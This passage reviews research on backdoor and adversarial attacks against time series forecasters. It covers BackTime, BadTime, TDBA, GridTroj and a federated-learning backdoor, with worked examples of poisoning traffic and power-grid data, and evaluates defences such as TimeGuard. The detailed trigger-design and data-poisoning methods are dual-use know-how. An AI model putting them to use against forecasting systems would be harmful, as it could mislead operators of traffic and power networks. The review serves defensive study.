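A moving-target defence denies the attacker a fixed model to study. Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (*MorphStrata*, 2026) make a pool of copies of one trained transformer by adding random noise to the weights. They adversarially train each copy, then average the forecasts of several copies, picked at random each time. Their variant, MorphStrata, adds the noise to only one part of each copy, such as its attention layers. The table gives root mean squared errors when the attacker can change each reading by up to half of the data's range.

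| Data and attack | Single undefended model | Pool with noise in all weights | MorphStrata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance energy, BIM | 3.865 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Electricity load, BIM | 0.396 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Jena weather, PGD | 0.434 | 0.157 | 0.165 |
| Jena weather, FGSM | 0.159 | 0.072 | 0.303 |

The headline claim of a 98 per cent reduction in error comes from the first row. On the Jena weather data under FGSM, MorphStrata's error was nearly twice that of the undefended model. The FGSM attack in these tests was mostly random noise, with one small gradient step of 0.02 added, so MorphStrata may simply have become worse at handling noisy weather data.

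Only the pools had adversarial training, so the comparison can't show how much the switching contributed. Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained a separate pool for each attack, but a real operator wouldn't know which attack to prepare for. Building the pool took 6 to 91 times as long as training the single model.

Because the pool stays the same after training, an attacker who obtained all the copies could look for one input change that worsens their average forecast. The random choice would then offer little protection. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work.

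### Attackers who know the defence, and foundation models

There is little evidence that these defences work against informed attackers. Anand and Pappas gave their attacker full knowledge of the forecaster and the detector, but their PGD search was sometimes very weak. Anand and colleagues tested an attacker who could query the detector, but only in ten trials on a toy system. Smoothing is the exception, because a correct certificate covers every attack within its limit, even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

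None of these studies tests a defence on a foundation model used for forecasting. TimesFM appears only as a detector, and the other experiments use models trained for a particular task. Adversarial training would be awkward for an operator who chose a foundation model to avoid training. Smoothing and external detectors are easier to add because they need only the model's inputs and outputs. A foundation model could still forecast poorly with the noise that smoothing adds, so the operator would have to measure its error on unaltered inputs again with smoothing on.

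## How backdoors are planted in time series models

A forecaster can have a backdoor even if its operator adversarially trained or smoothed it. The evidence available to a defender depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. If the attacker poisoned the training data, the false readings may still be in the archive. If the attacker ran the training, the archive may contain no false readings, and the defender can examine only the finished model and the trigger in the live data.

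### Triggers for classifiers

Planting a backdoor in a classifier is comparatively simple, and most of the ingenuity goes into designing the trigger. Each training example is a separate series with one label, so the attacker adds the trigger to some of the series and changes their labels to the chosen class.

TimeTrojan, a 2022 attack on time series classifiers, uses either fixed random noise or an adversarial perturbation as its trigger, and both work, according to *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024). *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that TimeTrojan uses gradients to find the time steps that most affect the target class and puts the trigger there. It then adjusts the trigger's values with differential evolution, a search that mixes candidate solutions and keeps the better ones.

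A fixed trigger repeats in every poisoned series, so a defender can look for it. Jiang, Ma and colleagues avoided this repetition by training a generative adversarial network to make a different trigger for each series. In such a network, one part generates examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real data.

In 2025, Huang, Zhang and colleagues introduced FreqBack, an attack that builds its trigger in the frequency domain. Any series can be written as a sum of slow and fast waves, and a classifier may react strongly to some of them and not to others. FreqBack measures how sensitive a given model is to each wave and builds the trigger from those that affect it most. The change can be spread thinly over the whole series, so a defender who looks only for a short, odd-looking stretch may miss it.

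TrojanTime, published by Dong, Sun and colleagues in the same year, needs none of the original training data. The attacker starts with a finished classifier, makes substitute data by adversarial augmentation, and retrains the model on it. The attacker also keeps the model's raw class scores close to those of the original and freezes the layers that hold statistics about the original data, to preserve normal behaviour. Checking the original training data would not reveal the attack, because the attacker never changed it.

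### How BackTime poisons a traffic record

Forecasting data has no class labels to change, so BackTime, the attack by Lin and colleagues, writes a trigger and then a target pattern into the record, as in the earlier traffic example. In the main tests, the trigger lasts four time steps and the target pattern seven. The forecaster predicts 12 steps from the previous 12.

First, the attacker decides when to poison. Lin and colleagues trained a clean forecaster on the PEMS03 traffic data and sorted the time steps into ten groups by the size of the model's error. They then poisoned one group at a time with the same simple trigger and trained a new model each time. The backdoor worked best where the clean model had made its largest errors. To account for cases where the real traffic happened to resemble the target pattern, they subtracted the clean model's distance to the target on the same poisoned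 data.

BackTime poisons the moments that a clean model forecasts worst. One possible reason is that ordinary readings at those moments are poor predictors of what comes next, so the trigger can influence the forecast more easily. Because these moments were always hard to forecast, a defender can easily blame the strange readings on an accident or a storm.

Next comes the trigger. The attacker wants one that suits the traffic at that moment, but it may depend only on earlier readings. BackTime compares the slow waves in the attacked channels over the whole record to work out which channels behave alike. A small graph neural network, which passes information between related channels, takes the six readings before the trigger and proposes four values for each channel. If $\hat g$ is a proposed value and $\Delta$ is the limit, the trigger value is

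$$g=\Delta\tanh(\hat g)$$

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so no trigger value can exceed the limit. Lin and colleagues needed this hard cap because the network kept making its triggers larger, even when they penalised large triggers. They also penalised triggers whose values didn't sum to roughly zero, which favours small ups and downs that resemble sensor noise.

The limits are 0.2 standard deviations for the trigger and 0.4 for the target pattern. Suppose a road sensor's counts have a standard deviation of 50 vehicles, which makes the limits 10 and 20 vehicles, and the last reading before the trigger is 200. If the network proposes 1.5, −0.8, 0.4 and −1.2, the attacker overwrites the next four readings with 209, 193, 204 and 192. The next seven readings might then become 200, 207, 213, 220, 213, 207 and 200, which form a cone-shaped bump.

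These limits allow larger changes than they appear to, because they apply to the distance from the last reading before the trigger, not from the true counts. If traffic had fallen to 150 by the fourth step, replacing that count with 192 would change it by 42 vehicles, more than four times the nominal limit of 10. The small target pattern can also do more harm than its size suggests, because a forecast that stays within 20 vehicles of the latest count hides the whole surge if rush hour is about to start.

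### Training the trigger without the victim's model

The attacker doesn't know which forecaster the victim will train, so BackTime uses a substitute, a transformer called FEDformer. After training the substitute normally for a while, the attacker alternates between two updates. One trains the substitute on the poisoned record, as the victim would. The other keeps the substitute fixed and adjusts the trigger network to move the forecast closer to the target pattern.

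Overlapping windows complicate the second update. With four steps of trigger and seven of target pattern, 34 training pairs contain at least one false reading. In nine of them, the whole trigger is in the input, and in seven of those nine, at least part of the target pattern is still in the horizon. BackTime gives each pair the weight

$$\beta=\frac{\text{steps of the target pattern in the horizon}}{\text{length of the target pattern}}$$

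if the input contains the whole trigger, and zero otherwise. The seven useful pairs get weights of 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 1/7. This weighting affects only how the attacker designs the trigger. The victim trains on all 34 pairs in the usual way.

The temporal poisoning rate understates how much of the record a defender should expect to find altered. At a rate of 3 per cent, the attacker picks 3 per cent of time steps as starting points and overwrites 11 readings per attacked channel for each one. If these stretches don't overlap, the attacker alters 33 per cent of the time steps. In the office's 90-day record, that would be about 780 starting points and 8,600 altered time steps. With 30 per cent of the sensors attacked, roughly a tenth of all readings would be false.

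### How well BackTime works

Lin and colleagues tested the poisoned data on three forecasters, including the type they had used as the substitute. The table gives the average distance on PEMS03 between the forecast and a cone-shaped target pattern.

| Forecaster | Clean model, no trigger | Fixed random trigger | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 28.63 | 29.30 | 20.83 |
| FEDformer | 39.86 | 15.70 | 14.05 |
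| Autoformer | 38.38 | 20.98 | 17.68 |
| Average | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 |

The average clean error rose only from 17.27 to 18.23.

However, the fall from 35.62 to 17.52 overstates the backdoor's effect. The 35.62 comes from clean models on inputs without the trigger. Since the trigger and the target pattern stay near the same level, a clean model's forecasts might also move towards the target if its input contained the trigger.

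The fixed random trigger is a more informative comparison. It lowers the average to 21.99 with random starting points and no trigger network. BackTime's additional components therefore account for about 4.5 points of the 18.1-point reduction. Most of that benefit comes from TimesNet, where the random trigger had no effect.

In some tests on PEMS04, another traffic dataset, simpler attacks matched or beat BackTime. The random trigger brought FEDformer's forecasts to within 16.67 of the target, compared with 25.92 for BackTime. BackTime's average on the dataset equalled that of a method that runs a forecaster backwards to estimate which readings would normally come before the target pattern. A defence that stops BackTime but misses crude fixed triggers would therefore leave models seriously vulnerable.

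On PEMS03, the attack still worked when Lin and colleagues halved the temporal rate to 1.5 per cent. Attacking more channels strengthened the backdoor at first but then weakened it. They suggest that more poisoned data makes the association easier to learn, until the relations between so many channels become too complicated.

### BadTime and long forecasts

A trigger placed just before the forecast has less influence hundreds of steps later. Xiang and colleagues designed BadTime for forecasters that predict 96 to 720 steps, and they assume a much more powerful attacker. The victim sends its data and model design to an outside training service that the attacker runs. The attacker can change the training procedure but not the model's architecture, which the victim can inspect.

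BadTime normally attacks the forecast for one channel by inserting a trigger into two channels. It scores how strongly each channel influences the target channel and picks the top two, which usually include the target itself. It then looks for the delay at which each chosen channel best predicts the target. Suppose the target is traffic on a bridge, and traffic on a ramp tends to reach the bridge 15 minutes, or three readings, later. BadTime then places the ramp's part of the trigger three readings before the forecast begins. A defender who checks only the newest readings, or only the channel with the strange forecast, could miss the trigger.

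BadTime builds its initial trigger by finding the point in the historical data where the target channel's next values were closest to the target pattern, then copying the chosen channels' preceding values. Training then alternates between updating the model and updating the trigger, with penalties for sudden jumps and for values outside each channel's historical range.

The choice of poisoned windows differs from BackTime's. About 30 per cent have futures that already resemble the target pattern, and the rest have futures as unlike it as possible. If they were all of one kind, the model could link the target to some feature they share instead of to the trigger. In tests on TimesNet with electricity transformer data, choosing windows at random raised the triggered error from 0.312 to 0.408.

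Across six forecasters and seven datasets, with 96-step forecasts, triggered error averaged 0.288 for BadTime and 0.673 for BackTime. Clean error rose by 0.7 per cent on average. The attack remained effective with only 1 per cent of training windows poisoned, instead of the usual 10 per cent.

These figures don't show that BadTime would beat BackTime if both attacks had the same access. BadTime gives the poisoned windows their own term in the training loss, so the attacker can increase their influence, while BackTime leaves training to the victim. In the transformer tests, the score fell from 0.781 for a clean model to 0.561 for BadTime with a standard training loss, less than half the improvement BadTime achieved with its own loss. Xiang and colleagues also describe BackTime as poisoning the windows whose forecasts are already closest to the target pattern, but it picks those where a clean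 model's forecast error is largest. If they tested it that way, the comparison is unfair to BackTime.

In another test, putting the trigger in two channels drawn at random from seven, instead of selected ones, raised the triggered error from 0.312 to 0.589. A random pair usually leaves out the target channel, so the result may mostly show that the trigger needs to be in the target's own history.

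BadTime is described as attacking 720 steps, but its target pattern fills only the first 55 per cent of the horizon, or 396 steps. On hourly data, that is still more than 16 days of false forecasts. At the 720-step horizon, BadTime's error on triggered inputs was 0.505, compared with 0.857 for BackTime and 0.960 for a clean model. This error covers all 720 steps, so it combines how closely the forecast follows the false pattern with how accurate it is afterwards.

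### Delayed patterns

In BackTime, the target pattern starts right after the trigger and at the same time in every attacked channel. In *Beyond Immediate Activation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed TDBA to let an attacker choose a different delay for each channel. For example, the attack could make a false traffic jam appear on a side road first and on the main road later.

The trigger has to carry information about the delay. For each channel, TDBA gives the trigger network a set of weights over the possible starting steps $d$, centred on the chosen delay $\Delta t$:

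$$A(d)=\frac1Z\exp\left(-\frac{(d-\Delta t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

$Z$ makes the weights sum to 1, and $\sigma$ is 1 in the tests. With a delay of three steps, the third step gets a weight of 0.40 and its two neighbours get 0.24 each. These weights let the network learn to produce different triggers for different delays. When Liu and colleagues removed them, the distance from the target on PEMS03 rose from 16.94 to 30.64 for one version of the attack.

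The tested delays are much shorter than those in the hypothetical examples, where false congestion starts one hour after the trigger on a highway and two and a half hours after it near metro stations. The tested forecasters predict only 12 steps ahead, which is one hour of traffic data. The pattern takes up seven of those steps, so it can start at most five steps late, a delay of 25 minutes.

One version of TDBA generates triggers with a graph network like BackTime's. On PEMS03, it reduced the average distance from the target to 17.21, compared with 22.04 for BackTime. The test favours TDBA, because each BackTime model was trained with one fixed delay but tested on inputs that required random delays. A simpler method, which copies the readings preceding the closest natural match to the target pattern, reached 18.61.

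The other version generates the trigger from future values. As described, its input is the whole 12-step future with the target pattern inserted. The five steps outside the pattern would be real traffic that nobody has measured yet, so a live attacker would have to guess them. The results for this version, including the best average on weather data (3.48, compared with 23.22 for BackTime), may therefore be too optimistic.

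### Aiming at the decision

A false forecast does harm only if it changes what somebody does. An attacker who makes the forecast match a target pattern perfectly may achieve nothing if no decision depends on the forecast at that hour. Chen, Xie and colleagues (*Mind the Intention*, 2026) therefore plan their backdoor, GridTroj, around the costs of running a local power network.

GridTroj first raises or lowers one part of the day's forecast at a time, by up to 30 per cent, to see which change would cost the network most. It then searches past data for real stretches that would be expensive if they appeared in that part of the forecast, and slightly alters the most expensive ones to raise the cost further, so the target pattern stays close to something that really happened. GridTroj also selects which channels to poison based on how much cost they can cause, and it can split the trigger between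 several parts of the input if the model relies on more than one.

The tests simulate networks of 13, 33, 69 and 123 connection points. The forecasts cover one day in 15-minute steps, and software uses them to plan how to run the network. The table shows the relative gap between the result and the best possible plan, averaged over the four networks.

| Task | Clean model | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
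|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling voltage | 11.0% | 46.2% | 59.9% | 87.3% |
| Scheduling power at lowest cost | 1.3% | 13.3% | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| Both, with electric vehicle charging | 3.1% | 17.2% | 19.9% | 27.8% |

An attack designed around the operator's decisions, as GridTroj is, does clearly more harm. But BackTime, whose target pattern took no account of costs, still caused between 46 and 70 per cent of the extra loss that GridTroj did, so an attacker can do expensive damage without a detailed model of the grid.

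In one example, the backdoored model forecast too much solar power, so the planning software left the batteries without enough charge. The network had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt vehicle charging. When Chen and colleagues assumed that the operator could not limit charging, the software found no workable plan.

They also conclude that backdoors generally do more damage than evasion attacks. Their evidence is weak because they ran the backdoors on PatchTST, a transformer, and the evasion attack on an older LSTM, so the difference in damage could come from the forecasters.

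### Can anomaly detectors see the poison?

Papers on these attacks usually test stealth by running an anomaly detector over the poisoned data. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates the two perfectly.

Lin and colleagues describe BackTime's changes as imperceptible, and tested them with two detectors, GDN and USAD. Most results were near 0.5, but GDN reached 0.645 on weather data. Later papers tested BackTime again.

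| Test of BackTime by | Data | USAD | Second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Traffic, weather, transformers | 0.50 to 0.54 | GDN: 0.53 to 0.65 |
| Liu and colleagues | Traffic | 0.53 to 0.57 | none |
| Xiang and colleagues | Transformers, weather, exchange rates | 0.43 to 0.70 | GDN: 0.58 to 0.80 |
| Chen and colleagues | Power network | 0.66 | FCVAE: 0.73 |

BackTime is therefore harder to detect in traffic data than in some other kinds of data. The three later papers each present a rival attack, so their researchers had a reason to want BackTime to look detectable. *BadTime* also tests the two attacks on different inputs. It checks BackTime on a series containing both triggers and target patterns, but checks BadTime only on inputs with a trigger, because BadTime's attacker never shows the victim the poisoned training data.

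Even a high AUC may be of little practical use. GDN averaged 0.80 on ETTh2, a dataset of electricity transformer readings. But with the alarm set to go off on 5 per cent of clean data, it caught only 5.8 per cent of the poison, barely more than random checks would have found. GDN gave the poisoned readings higher anomaly scores than most clean ones, but the highest scores went to clean readings.

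A result near 0.5 shows only that a general-purpose detector failed. Checks based on simple knowledge of the equipment can do better. Chen and colleagues found that BackTime and BadTime could produce data showing solar power at night, or wind power that didn't match the wind speed. A one-line rule would catch the night-time solar power.

BackTime's method also leaves a more specific trace, because the attacker writes the same seven-step target pattern into the record hundreds of times, even though the triggers vary. Each copy starts from the traffic level at that point, so subtracting that level would expose the repeated shape, often in many sensors at once. GDN and USAD don't check for such repetition, so these tests can't show whether a targeted search would find it.

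### When buildings train a model together

An attacker may not need access to a central archive at all. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the weights to a server. The server averages the weights of $N$ participants and sends the result back for another round:

$$w_{\text{global}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i$$

This keeps household data private, but the server can't inspect the data behind an update. In a group of five buildings, one malicious participant supplies a fifth of the average.

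In *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, a study led from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026) compare general poisoning with backdoors in this setting. The models forecast buildings' electricity use, solar generation and the balance between the two. For general poisoning, the malicious participant alters its own training inputs by adding either random noise or the output of a generator network, with the same size limit on both. The generator learns to make a substitute forecaster as inaccurate as possible.

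The backdoor's trigger is a set of hours of the day, so the attacker does not need to tamper with the live input. The model is meant to forecast normally at all other hours.

General poisoning raised the error of the shared model by up to 131 per cent, and the backdoors raised local errors by up to 48 per cent. In both cases, the generator did more damage than random noise, and small groups of buildings were especially vulnerable. These maximums measure different things, so they don't show that backdoors are the smaller threat. Suppose a backdoor raises the error by 48 per cent in four hours of the day, and the error is normally the same at all hours. The daily average then rises by only 8 per cent, which an operator could easily overlook, so a defender should compare errors hour by hour.

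### How realistic is the access?

The attacks differ more in what they demand of the attacker than their similar results suggest.

| Attack | Access during training | Access when forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| BackTime | Can rewrite many channels of the record; doesn't know the victim's model | Four readings in a row in the attacked channels |
| TDBA | The same as BackTime | The same as BackTime |
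| BadTime | Runs the training | 14 readings in each of two channels |
| GridTroj | Can poison the data and test the effect of forecasts on the operator's planning | One or more stretches of the input |
| Karlsruhe backdoor | Controls at least one participant | None, since the hour is the trigger |

BackTime's default settings would be hard for an outsider to meet. They require altering 30 per cent of the channels, which on PEMS03 means 107 road sensors, far more than someone who had broken into one roadside cabinet would control. The attacker also has to edit the data after it is recorded, because the attack targets the moments with the largest forecast errors, and these are known only once the real traffic has arrived. An attacker who could tamper only with live readings would have to pick moments in advance. The results for random triggers suggest that this might still work on some forecasters.

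An insider with database access or a company that supplies the data could meet these conditions much more easily. Liu and colleagues point to operators who train private models on public or purchased datasets, which somebody may already have poisoned. If the traffic office trained from scratch on its own last 90 days of data, old poison would eventually drop out of the record, but a public dataset can stay poisoned for years.

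BadTime's assumption is more plausible for an organisation that buys its forecasting from an outside supplier. A dishonest training service would need no access to the archive, and it could realistically alter the two channels needed later. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the trigger could enter the live data through hacked meters, false readings inserted in transit or a compromised data supplier.

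GridTroj's attacker is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture or weights, but the attacker must still be able to learn how different forecasts would change the operator's costs. That requires a good copy of the planning software or repeated access to the real software. The procedure also produces both a poisoned dataset and a finished backdoored model. An attacker who can supply only the data would have less control than one who delivers the model, and might do less damage than the table of costs suggests.

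## Training safely on data that may be poisoned

An operator can rarely be sure that nobody has tampered with the training data. To protect the forecaster, the operator can delete suspicious data before training, limit what the model learns from it, repair the trained model, or check live inputs for triggers. Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025), the proposal for the European Space Agency's competition, notes that few people have tried them on time series.

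Nguyen and colleagues adapted thirteen of these methods to forecasting. Most barely weakened the backdoors, and the researchers used the reasons for these failures to design a new training method, TimeGuard. In their tests, the attacker could alter the training data but not control the training process. They planted backdoors in three forecasters (FEDformer, TimesNet and SimpleTM) using traffic, weather and electricity transformer data. The four attacks were BackTime, FreqBack adapted to forecasting, a fixed random trigger, and a "Manhattan" trigger copied from readings that naturally came before a pattern similar to the target.

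### Thirteen defences built for classifiers

| Stage | How the methods work | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Delete windows that stand out in a model's internal activations | Spectral, TED, TED++ |
| During training | Limit what the model learns from suspicious windows, or plant a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's | ABL, ESTI, PDB |
| After training | Train the finished model further on trusted data, in some cases after removing or masking parts of the network | Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD, IMS |
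| Live forecasting | Disturb each input, or the model, and look for unusual responses | STRIP, TeCo, IBD-PSC |

The filtering methods compare training examples that share a label, but forecasts have no labels. Nguyen and colleagues therefore used clusters of similar windows in place of labels. They left out methods that test every possible label in turn, because a forecast can take any value.

The next table shows how the first ten methods did against BackTime on the PEMS03 traffic data, averaged over the three forecasters. A good defence keeps the clean error low and raises the triggered error, which is the forecast's distance from the attacker's target pattern.

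| Defence | Needs trusted clean data | Clean error | Triggered error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Spectral | No | 18.7 | 15.2 |
| TED | Yes | 18.6 | 14.0 |
| TED++ | Yes | 18.6 | 14.5 |
| ABL | No | 18.8 | 14.5 |
| ESTI | Yes | 19.2 | 15.9 |
| PDB | Yes | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 18.9 | 18.2 |
| Fine-pruning | Yes | 18.7 | 19.7 |
| NAD | Yes | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| IMS | Yes | 18.4 | 14.4 |

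Filtering had almost no effect on the backdoor and made ordinary forecasts slightly worse. Poor tuning is unlikely to be the reason, since the researchers tried several cluster counts.

PDB did best. The operator adds a known mark to training windows and shifts their target values by a small fixed amount. When forecasting, the operator adds the same mark to every input and subtracts the shift from the forecast. This is meant to make the model respond to the mark instead of the attacker's trigger. In the tests, the mark was as long as the trigger, but a real operator wouldn't know the trigger's length. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that PDB does much worse without this knowledge, so these results overstate how well it would work in practice.

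Fine-tuning trains the finished model a little longer on trusted windows, which made up 5 per cent of the training set in these tests. How well it worked depended on the model. With a random trigger, fine-tuning weakened the attack on FEDformer considerably, raising the triggered error from 15.0 to 48.6. TimesNet's triggered error rose only from 19.4 to 20.3, and its clean error also rose, from 19.1 to 22.9.

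For the traffic office, 5 per cent of a 90-day record is four and a half days of unaltered readings. Nguyen and colleagues consider trusted data expensive because people can't reliably spot poisoned readings on a chart. But the office could copy each reading to a separate, locked store as it arrives. This would be cheap, though it wouldn't help if the attacker had tampered with the sensors.

### Why the poison is hard to find

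BackTime alters only some of the channels, which makes the tampering hard to detect in statistics computed over a whole window. If the office scores each sensor by how strange its readings look, and tampering doubles the score of 90 of the 300 sensors, the window's average score rises by only 30 per cent. A public holiday, which makes every sensor look somewhat unusual, could raise it as much. Deleting the window would also discard good readings from the other 210 sensors.

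Deletion is even more wasteful because each stretch that BackTime tampers with touches 34 windows. If these stretches started at random points, about 64 per cent of all windows would contain at least one false reading at the default poisoning rate, but only about 19 per cent would contain the whole trigger followed by some of the target pattern. BackTime instead chooses moments that are hard to forecast. These may cluster together and so affect fewer windows, but an operator who deleted every affected window could still lose a large part of the record.

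The training loss, which measures the model's error on each example, is also less useful for finding poisoned examples than it is in classification. When the same trigger repeatedly appears with the same label, a classifier usually learns that link before it learns to recognise ordinary examples, so its loss on poisoned examples falls early. ABL uses this early fall to isolate suspicious examples and then trains the model to forget them.

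A forecaster's losses on poisoned and clean windows soon become similar during training. The model is fitting continuous values in both cases, and because windows overlap, learning to predict one also improves predictions for its neighbours, whether clean or poisoned. ABL and ESTI both use the loss to separate poisoned windows from clean ones, so they did little against BackTime.

*TrojanTime* (2025) uses a different signal to defend time series classifiers. In a backdoored classifier, the later layers respond more strongly to triggered examples than to clean ones. The defence isolates the 5 per cent of examples with the strongest response and trains the classifier to unlearn them. In the tests, 10 per cent of the examples were poisoned, so even perfect selection would have isolated only half of them.

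It is unclear whether this would work on forecasters. Nguyen and colleagues point out that forecasters differ widely in how they represent data internally. Some separate trends from seasonal patterns, some convert the series into frequencies, and some process each channel on its own. A test that relies on certain layers may therefore work for one design and fail for another.

### Screening live inputs for triggers

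The three live-screening methods test how forecasts respond to changes to the input or the model. STRIP mixes the input with 100 clean windows and treats unusually steady forecasts as a sign that a trigger is controlling the model. TeCo adds noise, blanks out late readings, shuffles stretches and smooths the series, then checks whether these changes affect the forecast very differently. IBD-PSC changes the strength of some of the model's internal layers and looks for forecasts that stay almost the same.

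Nguyen and colleagues measured the detectors by AUC (also written AUROC), where random guessing scores 0.5. TeCo did best, averaging 0.551 across the random trigger and BackTime attacks on three datasets. Including the other two attacks lowers its average to about 0.53. Against BackTime on traffic data, TeCo scored 0.478, slightly worse than guessing.

Some AUCs were far below 0.5, the level expected by chance. When SimpleTM forecast the weather, IBD-PSC's AUC on the random trigger was only 0.047 because it nearly always gave triggered inputs lower scores than clean ones. Reversing its scores would have raised the AUC to 0.953. On TimesNet, with the same data and type of trigger, the AUC was 0.573, and reversing the scores would have made detection worse. An operator who has no examples of the trigger can't know which way to read the scores.

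The methods also made forecasting between 4 and 100 times slower, raising the delay from about 2 seconds to more than 200. Nguyen and colleagues call this impractical for real-time use. For an office that forecasts every five minutes, even the longest delay would just fit between forecasts, and the poor detection is the bigger obstacle.

### How TimeGuard chooses its training data

TimeGuard needs no trusted data. For each channel, it keeps a pool of windows that it treats as reliable, and the model learns to forecast the channel only from that pool. A window can be in the pool for a ramp sensor and outside it for the bridge sensor. The training loss is

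$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sum_{t,c}m_{t,c}}\sum_{t,c}m_{t,c}\;\ell\big(f_\theta^{(c)}(x_t),\,y_t^{(c)}\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the input window at time $t$, $y_t^{(c)}$ is the future of channel $c$, and $\ell$ is the forecasting error. The value $m_{t,c}$ is 1 if the window is in the pool for that channel and 0 otherwise. The model still receives readings from every channel as input, so the pools determine only which futures it learns to predict.

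TimeGuard builds and uses the pools in four steps.

1. **Predict backwards.** A second network with the same design as the forecaster trains briefly on the reversed series, predicting each window's past from its future. For each channel, TimeGuard selects the 20 per cent of windows with the lowest error. BackTime makes the trigger predict the target pattern, but the pattern gives little information about the trigger, since triggers vary and the pattern always has the same shape.
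2. **Look for near-copies.** TimeGuard compares the shape of each window, including its future, with all other windows in the same channel. It selects the 20 per cent that least resemble their nearest neighbours.
3. **Start small.** Windows that pass both checks form the first pool, and the forecaster trains on it for 10 epochs (passes through the data). The pool holds at most 20 per cent of the channel's windows, and would hold only 4 per cent if the two checks were unrelated.
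4. **Expand gradually.** Over the next 90 epochs, the pool grows from 20 to 50 per cent of the windows.

The backward check should help less against a fixed trigger. If the same trigger always comes before the same pattern, a network can learn to predict the trigger from the pattern as easily as the reverse.

To look for near-copies, TimeGuard uses a correlation $r_\omega$ that gives most weight to readings near the boundary between the past and the future. With 12 past readings, the weight and distance are

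$$\omega_\tau=\exp\left(-\frac{(\tau-12)^2}{2\cdot2^2}\right),\qquad d(i,j)=1-r_\omega(i,j)$$

where $\tau$ is the position within the window and its future. A reading at the boundary has a weight of 1, one two steps away has 0.61, and one five steps away has only 0.04. Each window's score is its average distance from its 20 or 32 nearest neighbours.

Correlation depends on the shape of the readings, not their level, so the check treats 200, 207, 213, 220 and 80, 87, 93, 100 as identical. This makes it well suited to finding BackTime's repeated target pattern. But ordinary traffic also repeats, and a Tuesday evening rush hour may look much like Wednesday's, so the check rejects many clean windows too.

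During the expansion, TimeGuard selects windows by both distance and training loss. To grow the pool to 30 per cent of the windows, for example, it first picks the 45 per cent that least resemble their neighbours, then admits the two-thirds of those that the model predicts best. It now measures distances only to windows outside the pool, where the poison should be increasingly concentrated. Choosing by loss alone would be risky because the model can also learn to predict poisoned windows well.

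### Rating the result

Nguyen and colleagues combine clean and triggered error in a forecasting defence effectiveness rating (FDER). With $C_0$ and $P_0$ for the clean and triggered errors of the undefended model, and $C$ and $P$ for those of the defended one, it is

$$\mathrm{FDER}=\frac12\left[1+\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{P_0}{P}\Big)-\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{C_0}{C}\Big)\right]$$

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and so does one that doubles both errors. Against BackTime on PEMS03, TimeGuard raised the average triggered error from 14.201 to 39.303 and the clean error from 17.607 to 18.048. The two terms are

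$$1-\frac{14.201}{39.303}=0.639,\qquad 1-\frac{17.607}{18.048}=0.024$$

and the rating is $(1+0.639-0.024)/2\approx0.81$. PDB, the best of the older methods, scored 0.64.

TimeGuard's advantage varied by dataset. These are the results against BackTime, again averaged over the three forecasters:

| Data | Measure | No defence | PDB | TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 traffic | Clean error | 17.607 | 18.967 | 18.048 |
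| | Triggered error | 14.201 | 22.397 | 39.303 |
| | Rating | – | 0.639 | 0.808 |
| Weather | Clean error | 10.768 | 11.732 | 10.716 |
| | Triggered error | 15.913 | 56.439 | 66.534 |
| | Rating | – | 0.827 | 0.874 |
| ETTm1 transformers | Clean error | 1.114 | 1.274 | 1.268 |
| | Triggered error | 0.805 | 1.422 | 1.443 |
| | Rating | – | 0.648 | 0.652 |

Nguyen and colleagues claim that TimeGuard raises triggered error to 1.96 times the level of the leading alternative while keeping clean error within 5 per cent of the undefended model's. Both figures come from PEMS03, and the first is an average over three attacks. On ETTm1 under BackTime, TimeGuard barely beat PDB, and clean error rose by about 14 per cent.

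TimeGuard also did worse than other defences in some cases, which the averages over the three forecasters don't show. When FEDformer forecast the ETTm1 data, six of the ten other methods rated higher than TimeGuard against BackTime. On weather data, fine-tuning the same model scored 0.942 and TimeGuard scored 0.883. An operator who has trusted data should therefore test fine-tuning too, since it is simple.

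TimeGuard also performed poorly with one forecaster, SimpleTM, on a much larger traffic dataset with 2,352 channels. It raised SimpleTM's clean error by 22 per cent and scored 0.566, below PDB's 0.612. Averaged over the three models, TimeGuard still scored higher than PDB, at 0.698 to 0.622.

Most operators will not know whether their data are poisoned, so it also matters how much a defence worsens forecasts when the data are clean. On clean PEMS03 data, TimeGuard raised the average error by 1.8 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues' results show an increase of 6.5 per cent for FEDformer, from 15.680 to 16.695, although they give 3.5 per cent as the largest increase for any of the three models.

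### Far from the target is not the same as correct

The rating rises as the forecast moves further from the attacker's target. Suppose 200 vehicles will cross the bridge, and the attacker wants the model to predict 100. A correct forecast has a triggered error of 100. A forecast of 300 has a triggered error of 200 and gets a higher rating, though it is as far from the true count as the attacker's target is.

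Clean error rises if a defence makes every forecast worse. But a model can forecast well on ordinary inputs and badly whenever the trigger appears, and neither number would reveal that failure.

As a rough comparison, the ordinary forecasts of clean models in the BackTime tests by Lin and colleagues were on average about 36 away from the same kind of cone-shaped target. TimeGuard's triggered error under BackTime is 39, close to what we would expect if the backdoor no longer works.

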